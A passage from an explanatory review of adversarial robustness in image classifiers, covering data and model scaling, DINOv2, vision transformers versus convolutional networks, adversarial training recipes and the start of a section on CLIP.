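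Taori and colleagues' results also suggest that higher ImageNet accuracy could account for much of Noisy Student's most impressive result, a 34-point gain on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models better than a ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. At that rate, Noisy Student's 2.9-point gain on ImageNet would predict at least 23 of the 34 points. This estimate is rough because they measured ImageNet accuracy on just the 200 classes that appear in ImageNet-A.

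They also checked whether models that resist PGD have more effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Among the models with more data or a deliberate robustness method, the correlation was −0.05, so in general the two were almost unrelated. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and robustness to blur, noise and other corruptions was 0.24. The relationship with PGD resistance depends on the shift, since one adversarially trained model did unusually well on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

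### A scaling trend for fixed alterations

A more recent study found a clearer benefit from scale. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion weights, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
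- semi-transparent masks of circles and other shapes, like those in CAPTCHAs
- a second, more adjustable type of mask made of nested polygons
- cutting out the main object and pasting it onto an artificial background
- the ImageNet-C corruptions
- replacing photographs with paintings, sketches and other artistic versions

Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of pictures a model first labelled correctly and then got wrong after the alteration, averaged over the six categories. They fitted one line to the number of training pictures and another to the number of weights:

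$$\text{success}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}(\text{pictures})$$

$$\text{success}=141.18-13.39\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

Ten times as many pictures therefore lowers the success rate by about 3.2 points, and a model ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4 points. On the second line, the success rate falls from 34% at 100 million weights to 21% at one billion.

These two effects can't be added together, because developers usually train larger models on larger datasets. Model size and dataset size had a correlation of 0.59 on logarithmic scales. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in size still lowered it by 12.53. The coefficients imply that models with ten times as much data were typically about 1.6 times as large, and this difference in size accounts for 2.7 of the 3.2 points that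 the first line attributes to data.

The separate fit may underestimate the benefit of more data. Zimmerli and colleagues compared two versions of BEiTv2 with the same architecture, one trained on 1.2 million pictures and the other on 14 million. Attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time against the first and 20.1% against the second, a difference of 5.3 points where the separate fit predicts about half a point. One likely reason is that the largest datasets come from the web and are less carefully selected, which hides some of the benefit of size. When they fitted one line to web-crawled datasets and another to the rest, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by about 4.4 points in both groups, but models trained on web-crawled data were about seven points more vulnerable at the same dataset size. Models trained on image-text pairs, such as CLIP, mostly did worse than the amount of data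 would suggest. Even on the line for datasets not crawled from the web, a success rate of zero would take about 263 trillion pictures.

The bigger problem is that, unlike PGD, these alterations don't adapt to the model. Zimmerli and colleagues call them black-box attacks because they don't require access to the model, but every network faced the same masks and corruptions, or random draws from the same range. The study therefore measures robustness to distribution shift, despite the word "adversarial" in its title. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should test whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

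Even choosing the worst alteration from their short list makes a large difference. The alterations fool the better BEiTv2 model 20.1% of the time on average, but one dense pattern of hexagons fools it on 69.0% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. Six people who labelled pictures with the same pattern stayed above 93% accuracy, although they only had to choose among ten classes.

### The same models under white-box attack

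The largest version of DINOv2 had the lowest success rate in that study, 10.3%. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers from Meta, trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures by self-supervision, meaning without human labels. Self-supervised training might, for example, reward a network for representing two crops of the same picture similarly. To use DINOv2 as a classifier, developers usually leave the network unchanged and train a single linear layer on top of it.

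If good results on masks and corruptions carried over to attacks, DINOv2 should do well against PGD. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, tested all four sizes on ImageNet. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tested the three smaller ones on finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, scored from 0 to 100%. These are the results without any defence:

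| DINOv2 version | Weights | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD | Photo search, clean | Photo search, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 80.0% | 0.0% | 84.5% | 0.5% |
| Base | 86 million | 83.4% | 0.0% | 88.2% | 0.5% |
| Large | 300 million | 85.5% | 0.3% | 88.9% | 0.5% |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 85.2% | 0.3% | – | – |

The attack budgets were moderate, at 3/255 for the photo search and 8/255 for ImageNet, where a limit on total distortion also kept the typical change below about 2.6/255. Having about fifty times as many weights raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures by 0.3 points, and the best of four slightly modified versions reached 0.9%. PGD fooled the largest model on more than 99% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, compared with 10.3% for the fixed alterations. Belousov and colleagues concluded that "larger capacity alone offers no protection".

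They also tested the smallest DINOv2 on PascalVOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Its accuracy was 94.9% on unaltered pictures, 94.6% after JPEG compression, 94.4% in greyscale, 90.8% after blurring and 0.0% under PGD at 3/255. *Beyond Classification* (2025) also describes how DINOv2 tolerates ordinary distortions but collapses under a basic PGD attack.

Much of this evidence comes from one research group at the University of Geneva, so independent tests would be useful. But a weak attack can't explain the results, because it would have made the networks look more robust than they are.

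Some studies find that self-supervision helps. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised networks with a supervised one, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. Averaged over many attacks, the supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5%, while that of the best self-supervised network, MoCoV3, fell from 74.6% to 40.5%. Çağatan and colleagues say the self-supervised models were consistently more robust, but three of the seven had slightly lower accuracy under attack than the supervised network.

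The averages also include many attacks that leave much of the accuracy intact, such as applying the same change to every picture in the dataset, so they can be far above a worst-case score such as AutoAttack's. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It acknowledges that many self-supervised models are more robust to corrupted pictures, but cites an earlier finding that DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, is no more secure against attacks on classification than supervised models.

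Larger models appear to benefit more from an added defence. Belousov and colleagues reduced each colour channel to three levels and spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, a technique called dithering that destroys much of an attack's fine detail. Under their strongest attack, this raised the photo-search score to 72.0% for the small DINOv2, 82.8% for the base version and 88.9% for the large one. The larger networks were better at handling the coarse pictures. Pulfer and colleagues trained a few extra inputs that the defender keeps secret, and reached 31.9% accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures with the small model and 63.1% with the largest.

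In both comparisons, however, the attacker prepared the pictures without taking the defence into account. Belousov and colleagues did test an attack adapted to dithering on the small model, using a substitute gradient like the attacks that broke defences in 2018. It lowered the photo-search score by only a few points, but some versions of it were very weak. One that always rounded the colours while searching for a harmful change left even the undefended network with 91.6% accuracy on PascalVOC, compared with 0.4% under the original attack. They report the worst result over several versions, which partly makes up for this, but a better attack might lower the scores much further. The improvement with size could therefore come from larger networks' tolerance of coarse pictures rather than from resistance to a well-informed attacker.

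### Why average-case gains need not carry over

A linear classifier shows how a model can become much better at handling typical changes but remain almost as easy to attack. Suppose it multiplies each of the d values in a picture by either w or −w, adds the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. The margin m is the total's distance from zero. A change to the picture causes an error if it shifts the total by more than m in the wrong direction.

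Random changes of size ε mostly cancel, as in the CIFAR-10 example with weights of 0.01. Their sum has a standard deviation of εw√d, while an attacker's changes add up to εwd. The attacker's total is √d times that standard deviation, or 55 times in the CIFAR-10 example and 388 times for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. The next table shows what happens as training increases the margin.

| Margin, in multiples of εw√d | Error rate under random changes | Values an attacker must change by ε |
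|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 388 (0.3%) |
| 2 | 2.3% | 776 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,164 (0.8%) |
| 388 | Practically zero | All 150,528 |

Tripling the margin almost eliminates errors under random changes. An attacker then has to change three times as many values, but still fewer than 1% of them. To be robust within the full budget, the classifier would need a margin 388 times the original. Average-case tests can't measure progress over most of that range, because the score is already close to 100%.

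Robustness to random changes and robustness to attack can be independent. Suppose someone replaces every pixel with four identical copies and divides its weight equally among them. Unaltered pictures get the same totals as before. Independent random changes to the four copies partly cancel, so their typical effect on the total is half as large. But an attacker can change all four copies in the same direction, so the worst case is as bad as before.

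Snow, blur and new camera angles can do more damage than random noise because they change many pixels in a coordinated way, but nobody chooses them to match a particular network's weights. A classifier trained on a large and varied set of images learns to ignore the patterns that such changes affect. If it learned to give zero weight to 1,000 of the 150,528 input values, natural changes to those values would no longer matter, but an attacker could still change the other 99.3%.

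This example doesn't fully explain Noisy Student's results. In a linear classifier, FGSM already finds the worst permitted change, so extra steps would add nothing. Noisy Student's results differ under FGSM and PGD because real networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original picture may poorly predict the effect of one large step. PGD recalculates the gradient after each step.

For any linear classifier, the worst permitted change to a picture reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Adversarial training minimises the loss after this reduction, so it penalises every weight, including those on patterns that never change in natural pictures. Ordinary training has no such penalty, and adding more pictures doesn't introduce one.

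## Vision transformers and other new architectures

Adding training data or weights does not change a classifier's basic design. Before 2020, nearly all leading image classifiers were convolutional networks, so their vulnerability to adversarial attack might have come from convolution itself. If so, a different architecture could remove it.

Capsule networks were an early candidate for a more robust architecture. A capsule is a group of units that represents one part of an object, including its position and orientation, and the network recognises an object when its parts all imply the same location for the whole. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) reported in *Matrix capsules with EM routing* that their capsule network resisted white-box attacks far better than a convolutional one. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) tried a wider range of attacks in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks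 to Adversarial Attacks*, and these fooled capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones. Later claims that vision transformers were more robust were disputed in the same way, with many more studies on each side.

### How a vision transformer processes a picture

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture. Each value in an early layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels, and information from distant parts of the picture only meets after several layers. A vision transformer, or ViT, works differently:

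1. It cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, with 768 values each.
2. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. One extra token belongs to no patch and will collect the information needed for the label.
3. In an attention step, every token takes in information from all the others.
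4. A small network processes each token separately.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4, 12 times in the "base" size and 24 times in the "large" one, it predicts the label from the extra token.

The attention step is

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

X is a table with one row per token. The network multiplies X by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when one token's query matches the other's key. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from getting too large. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a token's scores for three patches are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so its new value comes mostly from the first patch.

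There were reasons to hope this design would be more robust. Each token draws on the whole picture, so a disturbance in one place might matter less. Transformers had also usually withstood attacks on text better than older language networks, which some researchers attributed partly to training on huge datasets.

### Conflicting results in 2021

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) found that transformers had no robustness advantage over convolutional networks. Each network was attacked on 1,000 images it had classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. Every transformer had 0.0% accuracy under two strong attacks, Carlini–Wagner and a version of PGD with automatic step sizes. No transformer scored above 5.9% under ordinary PGD or a variant with momentum, and the convolutional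 networks scored 0.0% under all four attacks.

Three other studies in 2021 concluded that transformers were more robust: *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues), *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues), and *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges).

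Sorting the results by budget removes most of the conflict between them. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on attacked ImageNet-type pictures. The last column is for a ResNet-50 or a close relative, except in the bottom row, where it is for a ResNet-152.

| Study and attack | Budget | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack | 0.26/255 | 48.1% | 13.2% |
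| Benz and colleagues, PGD | 0.3/255 | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack | 0.77/255 | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Benz and colleagues, PGD | 1/255 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack | 2.6/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benz and colleagues, PGD | 3/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Mahmood and colleagues, PGD with automatic steps | 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Transformers have a large lead when the attack can change each value by about a quarter of a brightness level, almost none at one level, and none at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of four levels (4/255). Saving an attacked picture from either of the top two rows as an ordinary image file would round every value back to the original.

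Weak attacks also made some models look more robust than they were. In Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a large convolutional network kept 85.2% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack, compared with 56.3% for the large ViT and 23.0% for a small ResNet. Under PGD, a stronger multi-step attack, their accuracies fell to 0.0%, 1.2% and 0.0%, respectively.

Shao and colleagues also tested Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the picture. At the smallest budget, Swin scored 40.0% under 40-step PGD, compared with 28.2% for a ResNet-50 variant. Under AutoAttack, Swin fell to 7.9%, below the ResNet-50 variant's 13.2%. The standard ViT fell only from 55.4% to 48.1%. The advantage at small budgets therefore holds for some transformers, not for all networks with attention.

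Aldahdooh and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion suggests. Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, the smallest ViT was the most robust, but the ResNets were about as robust as the largest ViT and more robust than the middle-sized one. The attack took at most ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value starting from the original picture could reach the edge of its budget only by moving in the same direction at every step. Stronger attacks might have changed the ranking.

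Benz and colleagues noticed an apparent exception at their smallest budget, 0.1/255, where some transformers did worse than convolutional networks. The exception comes from counting ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. For example, a large ViT trained only on the standard ImageNet set got 44.9% of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 35.8% for a ResNet-50. But the ViT got 20.8% of these pictures wrong before the attack and the ResNet-50 only 7.0%, so the attack added 24 points of error for the ViT and 29 for the ResNet-50.

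### A guarantee for small changes

The lead at small budgets could in principle be an artefact of attacks designed for convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues therefore also measured robustness with randomised smoothing, which doesn't rely on an attack. It adds random Gaussian noise to a picture many times, cleans each noisy copy with a denoising network, and predicts the most common label. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change with a Euclidean length below

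$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the prediction. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 5%, R is 0.37. The two probabilities are estimates from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

For changes of length 0.5, a small ViT had a guaranteed accuracy of 39.7%, compared with 26.8% for a ResNet-50 and 34.8% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network redesigned with ideas from transformers. These results confirm the ViT's advantage, but again for very small changes. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture alters each value by only 0.33/255, whereas changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of 6.1.

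The guarantee also depends on how well a network handles random noise, and the ViT handled it better. With the denoiser, the ViT correctly labelled 64.8% of noisy pictures, compared with 47.8% for the ResNet-50. This is good average-case performance, like the larger models' results on masks and blur, and here it provides a small amount of worst-case robustness.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Shao and colleagues suggest that transformers lead because they rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns such as sharp edges and textures. To test this, they split PGD perturbations into coarse and fine components and added only one component to each image. At a budget of 2.6/255, the fine components alone reduced a ResNet-50 variant to 3.3% accuracy but left the small ViT with 40.4%. With only the coarse components, the two models were almost equal, at 59.0% and 59.8%.

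The comparison between coarse and fine changes is uneven because the coarse filter kept about 2% of the components and the fine filter about 73%, so the fine version contained much more of the original attack. The attacks were also filtered only after they were finished, and an attacker who searched specifically for coarse changes might find more harmful ones. With all the components included, both networks had accuracy of 1% or below.

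Networks that combine the two designs provide better evidence. Feeding a ViT features from a ResNet instead of raw patches raised its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 27.7% at the smallest budget. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this result, because a network that gets better at finding predictive patterns will also find more fragile ones.

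Benz and colleagues also found that ViTs rely more on coarse patterns. They suggested a second explanation, which is that a convolutional filter responds to a feature wherever it appears. To test this, they trained small networks to distinguish one picture of a vertical stripe from one of a horizontal stripe. Attacks on the convolutional network covered the whole picture with stripes, while attacks on a fully connected network mostly drew one stripe in the centre. The convolutional network was also the easiest to fool. The experiment used only two pictures, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't establish it, and they themselves call the link vague.

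Aldahdooh and colleagues' measurements fit the frequency explanation less well. They found that attacks on a ResNet were concentrated in coarse, low-frequency patterns, while attacks on ViTs were spread over all frequencies. But blurring and JPEG compression, which remove fine detail, did little to protect ViTs, as one would expect if the harmful part of those attacks was not mainly fine detail.

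### Matching the training

Most early comparisons used networks that others had trained, which differed in more than architecture. Many of the ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection, while most of the convolutional networks were trained only on the standard set, which is about a tenth as large.

Unequal training data does little to explain ViTs' lead at small budgets. Shao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million Instagram pictures, and it scored 8.1% under AutoAttack at the smallest budget, compared with 13.2% for a similar network without the extra data. DeiT, a ViT trained only on the standard ImageNet set, did almost as well as the pretrained ViT. A small version of DeiT that also learned from a convolutional "teacher" network scored 43.1%.

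The training recipe matters more than the architecture. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained a small DeiT with 22 million weights and a ResNet-50 with 25 million, each for 100 passes over the same data. Clean accuracy was 76.8% for the DeiT and 76.9% for the ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.26/255, the DeiT scored 22.1% and the ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. The transformer's lead was about four points, compared with 35 between the ViT and the ResNet-50 variant in Shao and colleagues' study. At 4/255, both networks scored zero.

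Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) objected to this kind of matching in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. DeiT's developers had trained it for 300 passes with several techniques that Bai and colleagues removed, so the shorter recipe put it at a disadvantage. Shao and colleagues had used each developer's own settings for a similar reason. A common recipe may suit one architecture better than the other, but separate recipes make it impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

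Pinto and colleagues compared two transformer families, ViT and Swin, with two convolutional families, ConvNeXt and BiT. They kept each family's own training recipe but pretrained all the models on ImageNet-21k. They found no clear winner when they looked at distribution shift, confidence and reliance on shortcuts. They didn't test pixel-budget attacks.

One test paired a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 picture, so that either half was enough to determine the label. Every network still scored at least 95% when the pictures were randomised after training, but all of them scored between 48% and 53%, close to guessing, when the digits were randomised instead. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned to use the easy digit and mostly ignore the harder picture.

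Bai and colleagues found that DeiT was better than a ResNet-50 on unusual and corrupted photographs, and attributed this to attention. Pinto and colleagues' results with ConvNeXt make that doubtful, and *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also disputes it. So even on natural shifts, the newer convolutional networks removed much of the evidence that attention gives a special benefit.

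### Attacks on patches

An attacker can also alter a small area of a picture without limit and leave the rest unchanged. Bai and colleagues tested an attack that pastes four textured patches onto a picture, covering at most 10% of it. Under this attack, DeiT's accuracy was 47.7% and the ResNet-50's was 19.7%, which looks like strong evidence that transformers are more robust to it.

However, the transformer's 28-point lead came from its training pictures, which had been altered differently from the ResNet-50's. DeiT's recipe includes CutMix, which replaces a rectangle in each training picture with part of another one. When Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with CutMix, its accuracy under the patch attack rose to 49.1%. With a second technique that randomly distorts pictures, it reached 52.4%, higher than DeiT's accuracy.

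Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, then designed a patch attack specifically for transformers. It picks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer and changes the pixels in that patch without any limit on size, to raise

$$J=J_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{l}A_p^{(l)}$$

J_CE is the usual classification loss, A_p⁽ˡ⁾ is the total attention that patch p receives in layer l, and α is a small weight. The attack is therefore designed both to cause a wrong label and to make the other patches attend to the altered one. When the two aims conflict, it drops the part of the attention gradient that would lower the classification loss.

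Softmax makes it easy for one altered patch to draw most of the attention. If all 196 patches have the same score, each receives 0.5% of the attention. Raising one patch's score by 6 increases its share to 67%. In an early convolutional layer, by contrast, altered pixels affect only nearby values.

A small DeiT was 18.7 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.26/255, but 16.3 points less accurate when the attack could change a single patch. Fu and colleagues also tried limiting how many pixels in the patch the attack could change, or how much it could change them, and found that which architecture did better depended on both limits.

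The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DeiT, because Fu and colleagues tailored the attack to its attention mechanism. For the ResNets, they chose the patch with a saliency map, which estimates how much each area affects the output. This was the strongest method they tried, but a stronger one may exist. Their results still show that the ranking of two architectures under one threat model is a poor guide to their ranking under another.

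### Attacks that don't transfer well

Transfer attacks are the clearest case where a different architecture helps. In Mahmood and colleagues' study, attacks computed on a BiT network fooled a large ViT on 5.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures, 15.5% of CIFAR-100 pictures and 11.8% of ImageNet pictures. Attacks computed on the ViT fooled the BiT network on 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3%, respectively. Attacks usually transferred much better between networks of the same family.

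Benz and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-type pictures with a budget of 16/255. This table shows the share of pictures that each network got wrong:

| Attack computed on | ViT, base size | ViT, large size | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base size | 100% | 84.7% | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 13.6% | 80.6% | 100% |
| No attack | 9.3% | 10.7% | 16.3% | 7.0% |

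The attack transferred from the ResNet-50 raised the base ViT's error by only about eight points and the large ViT's by three compared with the bottom row, even with a budget four times RobustBench's. ResNets and ViTs therefore seem to rely on partly different fragile patterns. Attacks would transfer better if they exploited chance patterns in the training data that every network finds equally useful.

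Part of the effect may come from the attacks used. Fu and colleagues cite two later methods that make adversarial examples built on ViTs transfer better to other models, so the 2021 figures understate what an attacker can do without access to the weights.

Mahmood and colleagues tried to use poor transfer as a defence by combining a ViT with a BiT network. The combination was highly robust to attackers who didn't know the weights, and it was no less accurate on clean images. It failed against attackers who did know the weights, because they could blend the two networks' gradients, weighted by the ViT's attention, to find changes that fooled both networks.

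### Adversarially trained transformers

Transformers might still have been better suited to adversarial training, but the first attempts went badly. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT on ImageNet at 4/255 with its normal data augmentation, it reached only about 4% accuracy against five-step PGD. Augmentation adds variety to the training pictures by altering them, for example by blending, cropping or distorting them. Combined with the attacks, the heavy augmentation made the pictures too hard to learn from. Increasing the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised the accuracy to about 44%.

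DeiT then scored 35.50% under AutoAttack and a standard ResNet-50 scored 26.41%, so the transformer again appeared more robust. The ResNet-50 used the activation function ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. DeiT used GELU, which has a similar shape but bends smoothly. When Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in the ResNet-50, its score rose to 35.51%. The smoother function probably helps because adversarial training relies on gradients to find good attacks.

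In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) used XCiT, a transformer with a modified form of attention. With ordinary training, a small XCiT had a clean accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 76.0% for a ResNet-50. With adversarial training and the usual transformer recipe, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.70%, well below the 35.51% of the ResNet-50 with GELU.

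*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* compared 32 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes to find which training settings affected robustness. The settings included all 16 combinations of four heavy augmentation techniques, and no combination gave better robustness than using none of them. The paper's "light" recipe omits all four, increases the attack budget gradually at the start of training, and uses stronger weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. On the full dataset, it raised the small XCiT's robust accuracy by 13.1 points, to about 41.8%. It also helped other transformers and ConvNeXt.

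This seems to contradict Bai and colleagues, who found that DeiT's accuracy under 100-step PGD dropped by 8.4 points when they removed the heavy augmentation. But at the same time they switched to the ResNet's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Debenedetti and colleagues kept an optimiser suited to transformers, so the switch may have caused much of the drop that Bai and colleagues found. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) also looks for better recipes, through changes to both training and architecture.

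By then, convolutional networks and transformers had begun to share design features. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but its GELU activations, larger filters and initial division of the image into patches come from transformers. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within windows, which makes it more local, like a convolutional network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) contributed robust ConvNeXts and ViTs that begin with a few convolutional layers instead of dividing the image directly into patches.

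The next table compares adversarially trained networks on ImageNet at 4/255. The ResNet-101, ViT, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are from ARES, a robustness project by Liu, Dong and colleagues. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) checked ARES's accuracies on the same sample of 1,000 pictures.

| Network | Family | Weights | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
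|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | Convolutional | 25 million | Bai and colleagues | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| Small XCiT | Transformer | – | Usual transformer recipe | – | 28.7% |
| Small DeiT | Transformer | 22 million | Bai and colleagues | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | Convolutional | 25 million | Bai and colleagues | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| Small XCiT | Transformer | – | Light recipe | – | 41.8% |
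| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 45 million | ARES, shorter | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| Best XCiT | Transformer | – | Light recipe | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ViT, base size | Transformer | 87 million | ARES, 300 passes | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million | ARES, 300 passes | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | ARES, 300 passes | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Transformers rank highest, but mostly for reasons other than their architecture. A new activation function added 9.1 points to the ResNet-50's score, and a new training recipe added 13.1 to the small XCiT's. The difference between families was much smaller when size and training were similar: 0.01 points between DeiT and the ResNet-50 with GELU, and 2.2 points between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. The 2.2-point gap amounts to 22 of 1,000 pictures, so a different sample could easily shrink or widen it.

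The ViT's 7.5-point lead over the ResNet-101 is weak evidence that attention helps, because the ViT has almost twice as many weights and trained for longer. The best evidence for an effect of architecture is the small XCiT's 6.3-point lead over the ResNet-50 with GELU, since neither was trained with heavy augmentation, though other details of their training differed. XCiT also did better than DeiT in Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, so the choice of transformer matters too.

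The light recipe isn't always best either. ARES trained its three most robust networks with strong augmentation, and these outperformed the best XCiT, although two of the three are probably larger. Strong augmentation may do less harm when a network is large enough and trains long enough.

In July 2026, the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench had an average robust accuracy of 46.7% and an average clean accuracy of 73.1%, according to *VanillaBench*. Swin-L's robust accuracy is far above average, and the gap between its clean and robust accuracy is 17.4 points, compared with 31.9 for the ResNet-50 with GELU. The largest adversarially trained transformers, which have around a billion weights and were trained on much more data, have scored higher still. New architectures have therefore been part of the progress with adversarial training, but they have made almost no difference with ordinary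 training at the standard budget.

### Do robust transformers see more like people?

An architecture could also make a network classify objects more as people do, which AutoAttack doesn't measure. Reznik and colleagues tested this with the four ARES networks. They used a picture generator to produce 1,008 images that two of the networks labelled differently with high confidence, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

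Each network agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to separate it from another network. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer about 85% of the time. The networks' low average is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because each human answer matches exactly one of the two disagreeing networks, so agreement has to average about 50% over the four. The small differences between the networks are more informative. If transformers had acquired a more human idea of the objects, people should have sided with ViT and Swin-L in most of their disagreements with the convolutional networks, but they didn't. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, they found a weak match with people only for the two convolutional networks.

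Agreement on images made for other networks doesn't have this built-in average. On the full set of images, another 17 robust networks from RobustBench agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement among people.

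## Models trained on image-text pairs

DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers learn from pictures with one label each. A caption such as "a frog sitting on a wet leaf" gives a network more information about what people see than a single label does. A network that learns to match pictures with captions might therefore rely more on the things people name and less on fragile patterns. OpenAI released CLIP, the best-known network of this kind, in January 2021.

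OpenAI's own argument for CLIP was about benchmarks. In its announcement, *CLIP* (2021), OpenAI compared ordinary classifiers to a student who passes an exam by studying only the questions from past years. CLIP can be tested on ImageNet without having trained on it, so it can't "cheat" in this way, and OpenAI expected its score to better predict its performance on other pictures.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

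Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder, which is either a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. For a batch of N pairs with picture embeddings u₁ to u_N and text embeddings v₁ to v_N, training minimises

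$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(u_j,v_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct caption for picture i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct picture for caption i. Training brings the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart, so the objective is called contrastive.

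The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose the correct caption has a similarity of 0.30 and two wrong captions each have 0.20. With τ = 0.07, the value Radford and colleagues started from, the correct caption gets a probability of 68%. With τ = 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, it gets 99.99%.

CLIP learned to match images with their captions in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch had more than a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 were correct. An earlier network, trained to write each caption word for word, learned to recognise ImageNet classes about 12 times more slowly.

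After training, CLIP can sort pictures into classes that nobody trained it to distinguish, which is called zero-shot classification:

1. Write a short caption for every class, such as "A photo of a frog."
2. Compute the text embedding of each caption.
3. Compute the embedding of the picture.
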